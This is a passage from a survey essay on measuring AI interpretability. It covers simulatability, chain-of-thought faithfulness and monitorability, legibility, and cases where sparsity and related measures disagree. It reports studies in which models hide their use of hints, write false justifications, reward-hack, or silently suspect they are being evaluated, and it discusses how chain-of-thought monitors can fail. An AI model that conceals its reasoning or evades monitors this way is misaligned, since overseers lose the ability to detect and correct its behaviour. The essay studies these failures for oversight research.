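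Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the baseline of predictions made without an explanation. They took 50 StrategyQA questions that GPT-4 had answered and wrote or generated seven kinds of follow-up to each. Some follow-ups replaced a word with a related one, and others changed "all" to "some". Then 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to the follow-ups, first without its explanation and then with it.

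Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The largest accuracy gain was 6 points, on follow-ups that added background facts. Accuracy barely improved on follow-ups that language models wrote freely, the kind Chen and colleagues used.

The volunteers' comments suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion they could apply directly to the new question. At other times, a persuasive but irrelevant detail led them to abandon a correct prediction. One volunteer reasoned that because the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous.

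Hong and Roth conclude that explanations consistently improve predictions by both people and language models. This seems too strong for people, since a 2-point change in a study of this size could well be due to chance. The rise in confidence is easier to believe and more worrying for oversight, because people who feel much surer but are barely more accurate may check the model less.

### Explanations from newer models

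Mayne and colleagues tested 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but used only language models as observers. The tested models answered a yes-or-no question about a short profile, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Each counterfactual was another profile from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, which avoided the strange inputs that automatic editing can produce.

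Across 7,000 pairs of profiles, every model's explanations helped the observers on average, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11–37% after normalising. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because the models didn't always give the same answer to the same question. Even an observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have reached a normalised gain of only 78%, compared with 36% with its explanations.

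Despite the average gain, between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight ahead and kill four men instead of swerving into four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men.

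The normalised gain depended heavily on the subject, averaging 43% on diabetes but only 6% on moral dilemmas. A developer could therefore make a model's explanations look much better or worse by choosing different test questions.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for unusual behaviour and mistakes in response to open-ended prompts. Five observer models, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, read transcripts with or without the tested model's explanation, then predicted its behaviour on changed versions of the prompt. The explanations did not improve any observer's predictions for either model tested, Qwen3-8B or the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. This result matters more for oversight than the success on medical profiles, because overseers most need explanations when a model does something strange.

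### Language models in place of people

Language models have largely replaced people as observers because they are much cheaper. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to compare methods, including SAEs, for finding concepts inside text classifiers. They ran 24,560 experimental settings for about $7.

Two studies compared these observers with people. Hase and colleagues used T5, a small language model, as the observer, and three of them did the same task by hand on 600 examples. T5 agreed with them fairly well about which explanations leaked (a rank correlation of 0.53), but less well about which ones helped (0.29). Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. On StrategyQA, the agreement scores were 0.49 and 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But that task was to judge what an explanation implied,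 which is narrower than predicting a model's behavior by any available means.

Hong and Roth provide the most direct comparison, and they found poor agreement between language models and people. On the questions that people also answered, their language model made the same yes-or-no prediction as the person only about 60% of the time. Explanations improved accuracy by about 30 points for a weaker language model and 15 for a stronger one, but by only 2 for people.

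Part of this difference may come from the scoring. Hong and Roth report how often the language models made a guess, which suggests that the models could decline, whereas people always had to choose. Without explanations, the weaker model's accuracy on one type of question was 40.5%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Explanations may have made it guess more often as well as more accurately. The language models also judged explanations from three models, while people saw only GPT-4's.

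Poché and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini models ranked the methods similarly, but the researchers acknowledge that there is "no actual proof" that people would produce the same ranking. When the classifier's categories had their real names, such as "Surgeon", explanations made no detectable difference, probably because GPT-4o-mini ignored them and classified the text itself. When the researchers renamed the categories "Class_0" and so on, the explanations clearly helped.

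Another approach is to train a model as the observer. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024), included as a chapter in Sun's *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), uses an "agent model" with the same architecture as the model under study. The researchers train one copy to imitate the original model from its inputs alone and another from inputs with explanations attached, then compare how well the two imitate it on new inputs. They treat the result as an approximation of how useful the explanations are to people, citing earlier evidence that such scores correlate with human evaluations.

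That evidence may not apply to every kind of explanation. After thousands of training examples, a network could learn to use patterns in the explanations that no person would notice. The agent also receives an explanation for each new input, so the explanation could leak the answer in a form that only another network can use.

An observer that knows more than a person creates the opposite problem. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models acting as observers can make predictions without using the explanation. If the observer can already predict the model, the explanation scores zero, even if it would have taught a person a great deal. In *Would this change your answer?*, researchers also trained models to give better explanations, and the new explanations helped weak observers but hurt strong ones. The score therefore depends on both the explanation and the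 observer, and it may change when researchers switch to a newer language model as the observer.

Using a weaker language model doesn't necessarily make the results closer to people's. In Hong and Roth's study, the weaker model's gain was further from the human gain than the stronger model's was. A predictor's similarity to the model under study matters as well as its ability. Hase and colleagues found that people and language models were each better at predicting their own kind, by about 13 points on average.

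A more modest use of automated observers is to screen explanations before testing them on people. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) compared trained automated observers with people on three tasks, using Hase and Bansal's results for one of them, to check whether explanations that helped the observers also helped people. Screening could save a lot of money, but if the observer is a language model whose training already covered the subject, it may filter out the explanations that people need most.

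## Chain-of-thought faithfulness

Most of the explanations in simulatability studies play no part in producing the answer. A chain of thought might, because the model writes it first and then uses it as input when producing the answer. Many researchers treat the text as a record of how the model reached its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought treated them as a way to make models interpretable. Among papers on medical AI, the share was 38%.

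### Four properties of the text

"Faithful" can refer to several properties of a chain of thought, and each needs a different test.

| Property | What it means | How researchers test it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal role | The answer depends on the text | Cut the text short, corrupt it or reword it, and see whether the answer changes |
| Disclosure | The text mentions what influenced the answer | Add a hint or remove a fact, and check whether the text mentions its influence |
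| Legibility | A reader can follow the text | Have people or a language model rate the text or answer questions about it |
| Monitorability | A reader can tell from the text whether the model is misbehaving | Give the text to a monitor and count what it catches |

To be faithful, a chain of thought must both affect the model's answer and disclose what influenced that answer. Suppose a model compares two job applicants at length and rejects one because of her surname, which it never mentions. The text is easy to read, and cutting it short might well change the decision, but an overseer checking it for discrimination would find no evidence of any.

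A chain of thought can be monitorable without causing the model's behavior. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) reports that models exploiting flaws in their training often write things like "Let's hack". A monitor can catch the cheating from such text even if the model would have cheated the same way without writing anything.

### The necessity argument

Why expect the text to reveal anything? Korbak and colleagues, a large group from several AI companies and research institutes, argue that for hard tasks a model has no choice. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues made a similar argument in another paper of July 2025. Spelled out, it goes:

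1. A transformer can do only a limited number of steps in a row before it has to output a token.
2. For a longer computation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the text serves as its working memory.
3. The most dangerous actions, such as sabotage that avoids detection, need long computations.
4. Models write in human language and use words in their ordinary senses.
5. So a person who reads the text sees the reasoning behind the most dangerous actions.

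The first two premises come from the architecture. Information in a transformer moves from earlier layers to later ones, and it can return to an earlier layer only through the text. If a model has 80 layers and each does one step, a computation of 1,000 consecutive steps has to pass through at least 12 written tokens.

Twelve tokens is about nine words, but chains of thought can run to thousands of tokens. So the architecture guarantees very little text, and most of what people read may depend on how the model has learned to write.

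Korbak and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their argument. It implies that some of the reasoning appears in the text, but the incriminating part could still be missing. Models learn the habits of human language from their training data, but nothing in the architecture prevents them from using words with private meanings. Some harmful actions may need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with important tasks. New kinds of models that do long computations in their activations wouldn't need the text at all.

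A weaker claim is that models tend to think out loud even when they don't need to. This helps a monitor catch misbehaviour, but the tendency could disappear, for example if developers penalise what models write. An innocent-looking chain of thought is therefore weak evidence of safety when the model could have done the task without one. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the success of monitoring so far has come from models needing to think out loud and how much from their tendency to do so anyway.

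Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that on easy tasks the chain of thought may be a rationalisation unrelated to the real computation. Poor experimental results on easy questions therefore don't refute the necessity argument.

### The hint test

The usual test of disclosure goes back to Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023). They put examples in the prompt that biased a model towards a particular answer. According to Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, the model's answers followed the bias, but its chains of thought gave other reasons and didn't refer to the biasing examples. Later studies mostly use a more explicit hint:

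1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep the runs in which the answer changes to match the hint.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought mention the hint's influence.

If the model changes its answer to match the hint on 40 of 100 questions and mentions the hint in 10 of those 40 cases, the disclosure rate is 25%.

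Some of those answers might have changed anyway, because models don't always answer the same question in the same way. Suppose the model would have switched to the hinted option on 8 questions without any hint. Then the hint can account for only about 32 of the 40 changes, and the disclosure rate rises to 10/32, or about 31%. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, express this correction as

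R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

M = min(1, π / R)

Here p₁ and p₀ are the rates at which the model gives the hinted answer with and without the hint. When the hint is present, π is the share of hinted answers whose reasoning discloses the hint's influence, and R is the smallest share of hinted answers that the hint could have influenced. In the example, R is 0.32/0.40 = 0.8, so M is 0.25/0.8 = 0.31.

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) instead subtracts the chance rate from the rate of concealed changes. In the example, this gives 30 − 8 = 22 per 100 questions. A model that rarely follows hints scores well on this measure even if it never discloses one. *CRoS* (2026) uses open-ended questions, on which a model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

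Searching for keywords can overstate how often models disclose a hint, because a model may mention the hint only to dismiss it. The result also depends on which text researchers search. In a keyword count on open-weight reasoning models, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that 87.5% of chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers shown to users did.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises another objection, which is that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because leaving something out doesn't make the rest false. The steps it includes may be real, but the omission still matters if the overseer needed to know what was left out. A low score on the hint test is therefore good evidence of poor disclosure but weaker evidence that the model made up its reasoning.

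### Changing the reasoning

The hint test changes the question and leaves the model to write its own reasoning. Lanham and colleagues kept the question and changed the reasoning. Their main model had 175 billion parameters and wrote about four sentences on average before answering. They tried four kinds of change on eight sets of multiple-choice questions:

- They cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, to see whether the rest mattered.
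- They inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
- They had a language model paraphrase the reasoning, which should destroy any information hidden in the exact wording.
- They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, to see whether extra computing time alone would help.

In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning, it calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and picked 4.67%. The model was clearly using the altered number from its reasoning, because the question still contained 24%.

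The model relied on its reasoning much more for some tasks than for others. The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. Replacing the reasoning with dots gave no better accuracy than answering without any reasoning, and paraphrasing the reasoning hardly affected accuracy. Lanham and colleagues therefore found no sign that this 2023 model did hidden computation or hid information in the wording of its reasoning.

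Larger models often relied less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model, probably because the larger model could already answer many of the questions without reasoning. The test therefore partly measures how easy a task is for a model. A model that can add 17 and 25 in a single step may answer 42 no matter how much someone corrupts its written reasoning, but the original reasoning could still accurately describe how it adds.

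Lanham and colleagues recognise that reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't affect the answer. They had no independent way to find out how the model really reached its answers, so each test can rule out only one kind of failure.

A chain of thought can also pass these tests and fail the hint test. Suppose a hint makes a model favour option C, and the model writes a few sentences arguing for C without mentioning the hint. Deleting those sentences may well change the answer, which would show that they influence it, even though they leave out why the model favoured C.

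### The 2025 results and newer models

In April 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the hint test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Some hints were innocuous, such as a professor's opinion or the answer hidden in metadata. Others were more worrying, such as a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system and giving it the answer.

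When the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time on average and R1 39%. For the class of hints that included the message about unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* gives 20% for Claude and 29% for R1 on potentially harmful prompts as a group. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

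Chen and colleagues at Anthropic then tested whether training a model to rely more on its reasoning would improve disclosure. They rewarded an earlier version of Claude for correct answers to difficult maths and coding problems. Disclosure rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to choose those answers more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often wrote false justifications for the wrong answer.

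The results apply to models that are now old, and Anthropic acknowledges that quizzes with planted hints are artificial. The questions also weren't hard enough to require a chain of thought, and a model can use the professor's opinion just by copying an answer letter.

Newer models still conceal their use of simple hints. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and all of them followed simple hints more often than chance would predict, often without saying so. A forum post about the study, *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, adds that how often a model follows hints is unrelated to how often it conceals this. A single score combining the two could be misleading.

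The test can also produce too few usable cases. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes an Anthropic report that Claude Opus 4 used the clues "substantially less frequently" than earlier models, and in some settings hardly at all. If only 3 answers in 100 change when the clue is added, and 2 of those would have changed anyway, the disclosure rate means very little. The post nonetheless argues that such tests still mostly work.

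### Influences that take reasoning to use

METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes the best-known reply to these results. METR, which evaluates AI models, gave models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise answer, then had an automated monitor read their reasoning. When a model needed a chain of thought to use the clue, the monitor could almost always tell from the text that the model was using it.

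METR's test measures monitorability, a more lenient standard than disclosure. A model that works through a clue line by line reveals that it used the clue, even if it never states that the clue determined its answer. Reasoning can therefore fail a disclosure test and still be informative to an overseer.

In the study of eleven models, concealed use of complex hints likewise fell close to the chance rate for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often, but it nearly always disclosed them. The forum post points out that whether a model needs written reasoning depends on the model as well as the task, so developers have to repeat the test for each new model. Models also often disclosed hints when they didn't need to, but this habit could disappear if training rewarded them for evading monitors.

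These results support the necessity argument for hints that a model has to work out. But even when a task requires written reasoning, a particular influence on the answer may not require it. Bürger and colleagues looked for such influences in a medical task where a model chooses among ten thyroid conditions.

They removed one fact about a patient at a time, such as sex, and sampled at least a thousand chains of thought with and without it. For instance, if the model gives the correct diagnosis 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, the fact must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. To make sure the reasoning was necessary, they kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct answer without reasoning. They then used a language model to check whether each chain of thought used the fact or merely repeated it.

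For Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and another entry in the patient's record, "query on thyroxine", influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never mentioned either influence. They can't be rationalisations of answers the model already had, because it couldn't have reached those answers without a chain of thought.

Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model reasoned its way to a shortlist and applied the patient's sex only at the end. They took reasoning written without the fact and added the fact just as the model settled on an answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the other entry, so the influence seems to have worked mostly through the reasoning, perhaps by slightly changing many of the steps.

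Bürger and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought becomes monitorable when the model has to devote many consecutive steps to the influence. A detailed plan to escape detection would probably require this, but a slight bias against certain patients or a slight reluctance to do well on a safety test might not.

The experiments tested only harmless behaviour, in models with at most 31 billion parameters. A model could also get a perfect score just by claiming that every fact in the record mattered. But the findings show that requiring a chain of thought for the task isn't enough to make every important influence visible.

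### Legibility

A chain of thought can be useful to a model and still be hard for people to read. Emmons and colleagues score chains of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage. Legibility measures whether a person with the same language skills as the user could follow the text. Coverage measures whether the text contains all the steps that person would need to reach the same answer. A complete proof in a language the user can't read would score 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

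They had Gemini 2.5 Pro do the scoring. To check its scores, they damaged good chains of thought, for example by encoding them or deleting an important step, and confirmed that the scores fell. They then scored five reasoning models on hard questions that the models had answered correctly. Average legibility was between 97% and almost 100% of the maximum score, and average coverage was between 95% and 99%.

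Human ratings gave a less favourable picture. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) showed 100 participants questions about when events happened, along with an answer and one of four kinds of reasoning, with each participant seeing only one kind. The statement "I could follow each step in the reasoning without confusion" scored 3.46 out of 5 for DeepSeek-R1's original reasoning, 4.54 for summaries of it, 4.28 for explanations written afterwards, and 4.84 for short, correct reasoning generated by an algorithm. Participants also rated the original reasoning 4.65 for mental demand, compared with 2.31 for the algorithm's.

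Bhambri and colleagues then trained four small language models on each kind of reasoning. R1's original text gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, while the algorithm's reasoning, which people had found easiest to follow, was among the least useful. So text can be good training material even if it is unpleasant to read, though this doesn't mean that R1 itself needs hard-to-read text to solve problems.

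Gemini had given R1's reasoning 99.2% for legibility. The two studies used different questions, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the scoring rules probably explain some of the gap. Emmons and colleagues don't deduct points for long-windedness or exploring wrong paths. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) penalizes length, repetition and backtracking, and also tests whether a weaker model can continue the reasoning from partway through. A rambling but clear chain of thought could therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other. Rambling matters in oversight because it slows down anyone who has thousands of chains of thought to read.

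Ratings measure only whether people feel they can follow the text. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people could tell which sentences affected later ones. They removed one sentence at a time from reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B about simple maths problems, and had the model rewrite a later sentence. Then 80 participants answered 50 questions, choosing in each which of four earlier sentences would change the later one if removed.

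Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Their accuracy was 38% for R1's reasoning and 21% for Qwen's. Neither spending longer on a question nor having experience with AI helped. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same sentence, but that choice was correct only 40% of the time.

These results are weaker evidence of misunderstanding than they look. In one problem, James runs several 60-metre sprints, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without it the model starts the next sentence differently. A more natural choice is an earlier sentence that gives the distance, but removing it makes no difference, presumably because the question also gives the distance. A person could get this wrong and still understand how the model solved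 the problem.

The study does show that people are bad at guessing which sentences influence a model's writing. That matters if an overseer wants to know which sentence led to a harmful decision, but it matters less if the overseer only wants to notice a harmful plan in the text.

Better presentation may make reasoning easier to read but could also make people overconfident. *ReTrace* (2025) turned chains of thought into interactive diagrams, and participants became more confident that they could understand the model's reasoning. In Hong and Roth's study of simulatability, explanations also made people much more confident but barely improved their predictions.

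## Cases in which the stand-ins disagree

The five stand-ins tend to agree on simple objects. A decision tree with three questions is short and easy to predict, and anyone can name its parts. The stand-ins disagree most clearly on made-up objects that do very well on one and badly on another. Nobody would build most of these objects on purpose, but training that rewards only one stand-in could produce something similar.

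### A lookup table

Suppose a bank uses a table to decide on loans. Applicants answer 30 yes-or-no questions, and the table has a row for every possible set of answers, about 1.07 billion rows. The bank chose "approve" or "reject" for each row by flipping a coin.

The table is perfectly sparse, since exactly one row applies to any applicant, and perfectly monosemantic, since each row responds to a single set of answers. But its description length is about as high as possible. The decisions take 1.07 billion bits and almost certainly can't be stated in many fewer, because there are so few short programs that fewer than one in 500 tables of this size could be shortened by 10 bits or more.

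If the bank had instead approved everyone with at least 20 yeses, the table would be just as large, but one sentence could replace it. Anyone using description length therefore has to decide whether to measure the model as built or the function it computes.

Simulatability depends on whether the observer can keep the table. With it, they can look up the row and predict the output correctly every time. Someone who studied 1,000 rows and then gave the table back would do no better than chance on the remaining rows.

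### A short program that nobody can predict

A cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells, together with a rule for making the next row from the last. In the one called Rule 30, each new cell depends on the three cells above it: left, centre and right. The new cell is black if exactly one of these statements is true:

- The left cell is black.
- The centre cell or the right cell (or both) is black.

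The three cells above have eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify the rule. If the first row has a single black cell, the middle column begins black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white. Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30* reports that nobody has proved whether this column ever repeats.

Stephen Wolfram explains in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* that finding the nth cell in the center column of Rule 30 by running the rule takes about n² cell updates. The 1,000th cell would take about a million updates, or about 12 days without a break at one per second. One of the prize problems is whether a shortcut exists. On the Wolfram Science site, Wolfram recalls spending a huge amount of time looking for one. His lack of progress led him to the idea of computational irreducibility, that for some processes there is no faster way to find the result than to run them.

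Rule 30 has a very short description length but very poor simulatability. A person can memorise the rule and still have to guess the colour of the 1,000th cell, although a laptop could find it almost instantly. Monosemanticity is also poor, because after 1,000 steps a cell can depend on any of 2,001 cells in the starting row, and nobody has a simple description of the starting rows that turn it black. The connections are sparse, since each cell depends on only three others, but the activations are not, since about half the cells in the middle column are black.

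### A dictionary with one entry per input

An SAE dictionary with a separate entry for every input has an L0 of 1, but its description length is very long if the dictionary is included. Each entry is also monosemantic, if "this exact input" counts as a concept. The entries couldn't be scored with the intruder test, because only one input activates each.

The bank's table was the model, so reading it gave the right answer. This dictionary is supposed to explain a model, but it only records the model's activations on each passage. It has no entry for a new passage, so a reader can only find the most similar old one and assume the model will treat the two alike. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare extremely sparse SAEs to this method, known as k-nearest neighbours.

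Showing students the most similar example was one of the two kinds of explanation that clearly helped in Hase and Bansal's experiment. But the students still had to work out what the two examples had in common, which an explanation should have told them.

### A sparse circuit without concepts

Suppose a network predicts whether a parcel will arrive late, and researchers find that four units do the whole job. One of them fires when

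0.31 × (weight in kilograms) − 0.87 × (last digit of the postcode) + 0.4 × (hour of dispatch) > 2

and the other three are similar. The circuit is very sparse. At eight bits per number, its description is under 200 bits long. With a calculator, a person can predict every output in a couple of minutes.

Only monosemanticity exposes a problem with the circuit that predicts late parcels, because the parcels that activate a unit share no feature that a person would recognise. Someone using the circuit would know that a parcel will be late but could explain why only by repeating the arithmetic. The circuit's description is short only when written in numbers, since no everyday phrase could replace the formula.

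The forum post *Do we need sparsity afterall?* describes a milder disagreement in Gemma-2-2B. It reports small sets of neurons that strongly affect the model's behaviour, but expresses less confidence that people could make sense of them. Many had a role, such as suppressing generic words, rather than a recognisable subject.

### Misleading reasoning and unreadable reasoning

Suppose an AI model handles refund requests and refuses every customer who writes from a free email address. Its chain of thought is easy to read but unfaithful, because it always cites the shop's 30-day limit on returns rather than the email address.

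Whether a simulatability test detects this depends on the test cases. If the two rules agree on 95% of ordinary requests, a reader who believes the stated reason will predict the model's output correctly 95% of the time. If researchers change only the email address, the same reader will expect the same output and be wrong every time.

Description length might not detect it either. Over 1,000 decisions, correcting the reader's mistakes takes about 286 bits, so the true explanation gives a shorter total only if it takes less than 286 bits more to state than the false one. A rule about email addresses would easily fit within that limit, but a slight bias spread over hundreds of reasoning steps might not, in which case the two-part code would be shorter with the false explanation.

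Real models often omit an influence instead of inventing a rule, as the hint tests showed. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues looked for such omissions inside the model. They trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions indicated that Claude sometimes believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The descriptions could also be wrong, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods.

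The opposite problem, accurate reasoning that nobody can follow, has a close counterpart in mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It has passed several independent checks. Alpöge also tried to produce a readable version, but it was more than 250,000 pages long, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". At two minutes a page, reading it would take about four years of full-time work. Brumfiel (2026) asks in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution* whether anyone will ever understand the result.

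A proof explains why a statement is true, not how Claude found the proof, so it isn't a chain of thought. Mathematicians can also trust Claude's proof without following it, because a computer has checked the steps. No comparable checker exists for reasoning in ordinary English. An overseer with an accurate but unreadable chain of thought would have to trust another AI model's account of it.

### The verdicts compared

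The table collects the verdicts. A dash means that the stand-in doesn't apply.

| Case | Sparsity | Monosemanticity | Description length | Simulatability | Chain-of-thought faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Good | Good | Poor | Good with the table at hand, otherwise poor | – |
| Rule 30 | Good for connections, poor for activations | Poor | Good | Poor | – |
| One entry per input | Good | Good, but trivially | Poor | Poor on new inputs | – |
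| Circuit without concepts | Good | Poor | Good in numbers, poor in words | Good with a calculator | – |
| Readable, false reasoning | – | – | Depends on how long the truth is | Good on ordinary cases, poor if the real cause changes | Poor |
| Accurate, unreadable reasoning | – | – | Poor | Poor | Good |

A form with 1,000 plainly worded boxes, most of them ticked, is monosemantic but not sparse. A large, tangled network that approves every application is neither sparse nor monosemantic, but it is simulatable because anyone can predict its output.

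| Pair | First good, second poor | First poor, second good |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity and monosemanticity | Circuit without concepts | Ticked form |
| Sparsity and description length | One entry per input | Rule 30 |
| Sparsity and simulatability | One entry per input | Network that always approves |
| Monosemanticity and description length | Lookup table | Rule 30 |
| Monosemanticity and simulatability | One entry per input | Network that always approves |
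| Description length and simulatability | Rule 30 | Lookup table, if the observer keeps it |
| Faithfulness and simulatability | Accurate, unreadable reasoning | Readable, false reasoning, on ordinary cases |

Faithfulness can also disagree with sparsity, monosemanticity and description length, because researchers measure it on a model's text and usually measure the others on its activations or weights. Whether a model is sparse or dense, its written reasoning can be faithful or unfaithful to how it reached its answer.

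If someone can simulate a model perfectly from memory, the model must have a description short enough for a person to memorise, at least in that person's own concepts, because they need some description of it in their head to predict its output on every input. But a short description length doesn't guarantee that a person can predict the output, as the cellular automaton Rule 30 shows.

A person who can carry out all of a model's calculations, which is one meaning of simulatability, can also predict its output, which is the other. But someone who can predict the output may not be able to carry out the calculations.

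### Three stand-ins on the same neurons

Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire measured three stand-ins on the same neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, many neurons belong to groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of these groups.

To measure sparsity, Tigges and colleagues set all but the strongest activations in the chosen experts to zero. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

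To study monosemanticity, researchers traced which earlier neurons made a neuron fire and how later parts of the model used its output. They grouped firings that worked in a similar way into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for the vast majority of their effect, but some were still polysemantic.

They also tested how well descriptions predict a neuron, which is simulatability applied to a single unit. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and described it in words. Using only the description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. The judge also estimated the neuron's activations token by token. When the researchers deleted a neuron and substituted these estimates, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions could also be used to write text that activated neurons more strongly than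 anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. I find that result the most convincing, because it would be hard to achieve with a badly wrong description.

The three stand-ins broadly agree here, which supports Cammarata's more optimistic view of neurons. But testing on random text rarely reveals that a description is too broad, as with the feature for "don't stop". One of Goodfire's neurons responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The description "US states" would probably be enough to tell its Colorado passages from random ones. Passages about Utah, or about tornadoes in other places, would be a harder test.

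An accuracy of 95% may also be less useful than it sounds. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5% of passages, whether or not the neuron fires in them. An overseer who used the description to search 1,000 passages would get about 50 false alarms for one real case.

Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and the 73% figure applies only to strong activations. Weak activations seem to matter little on average, but they could still have large effects on a few tokens. For example, if the model's loss were 2 (measured with natural logarithms) and the whole 2.9% increase fell on 1% of tokens, the probability of the correct token would typically fall by a factor of about 330 on those tokens. An overseer looking for rare misbehaviour would need to know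 whether anything like this happens.

Selecting strong activations probably also makes the three stand-ins agree more. Tigges and colleagues report that the model depends more on stronger activations and that they can describe these more precisely. The stand-ins are most likely to disagree on weaker activations.

testingthewaters suggests another useful comparison, which is whether an explanation tells people more about what the model will do than simply reading the prompt. This is the same baseline that simulatability studies need, and a description can predict a neuron's firing very well without meeting it.

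The choice of model may have helped too. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that neurons in mixture-of-experts models are significantly less polysemantic than those in dense models, which use all their neurons on every token. A likely reason is that the router sends each expert only a restricted range of tokens.

### Share and count

How sparse a model looks also depends on whether researchers report the number or the share of neurons it needs. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended Goodfire's sparsity test to 23 open models, 17 dense and six mixtures of experts, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to keep its loss from rising more than 2.9%.

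In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose in the other families as well:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
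| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the increase may come from the test itself. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is a slightly stricter limit for them. This difference seems unlikely to explain a twentyfold increase.

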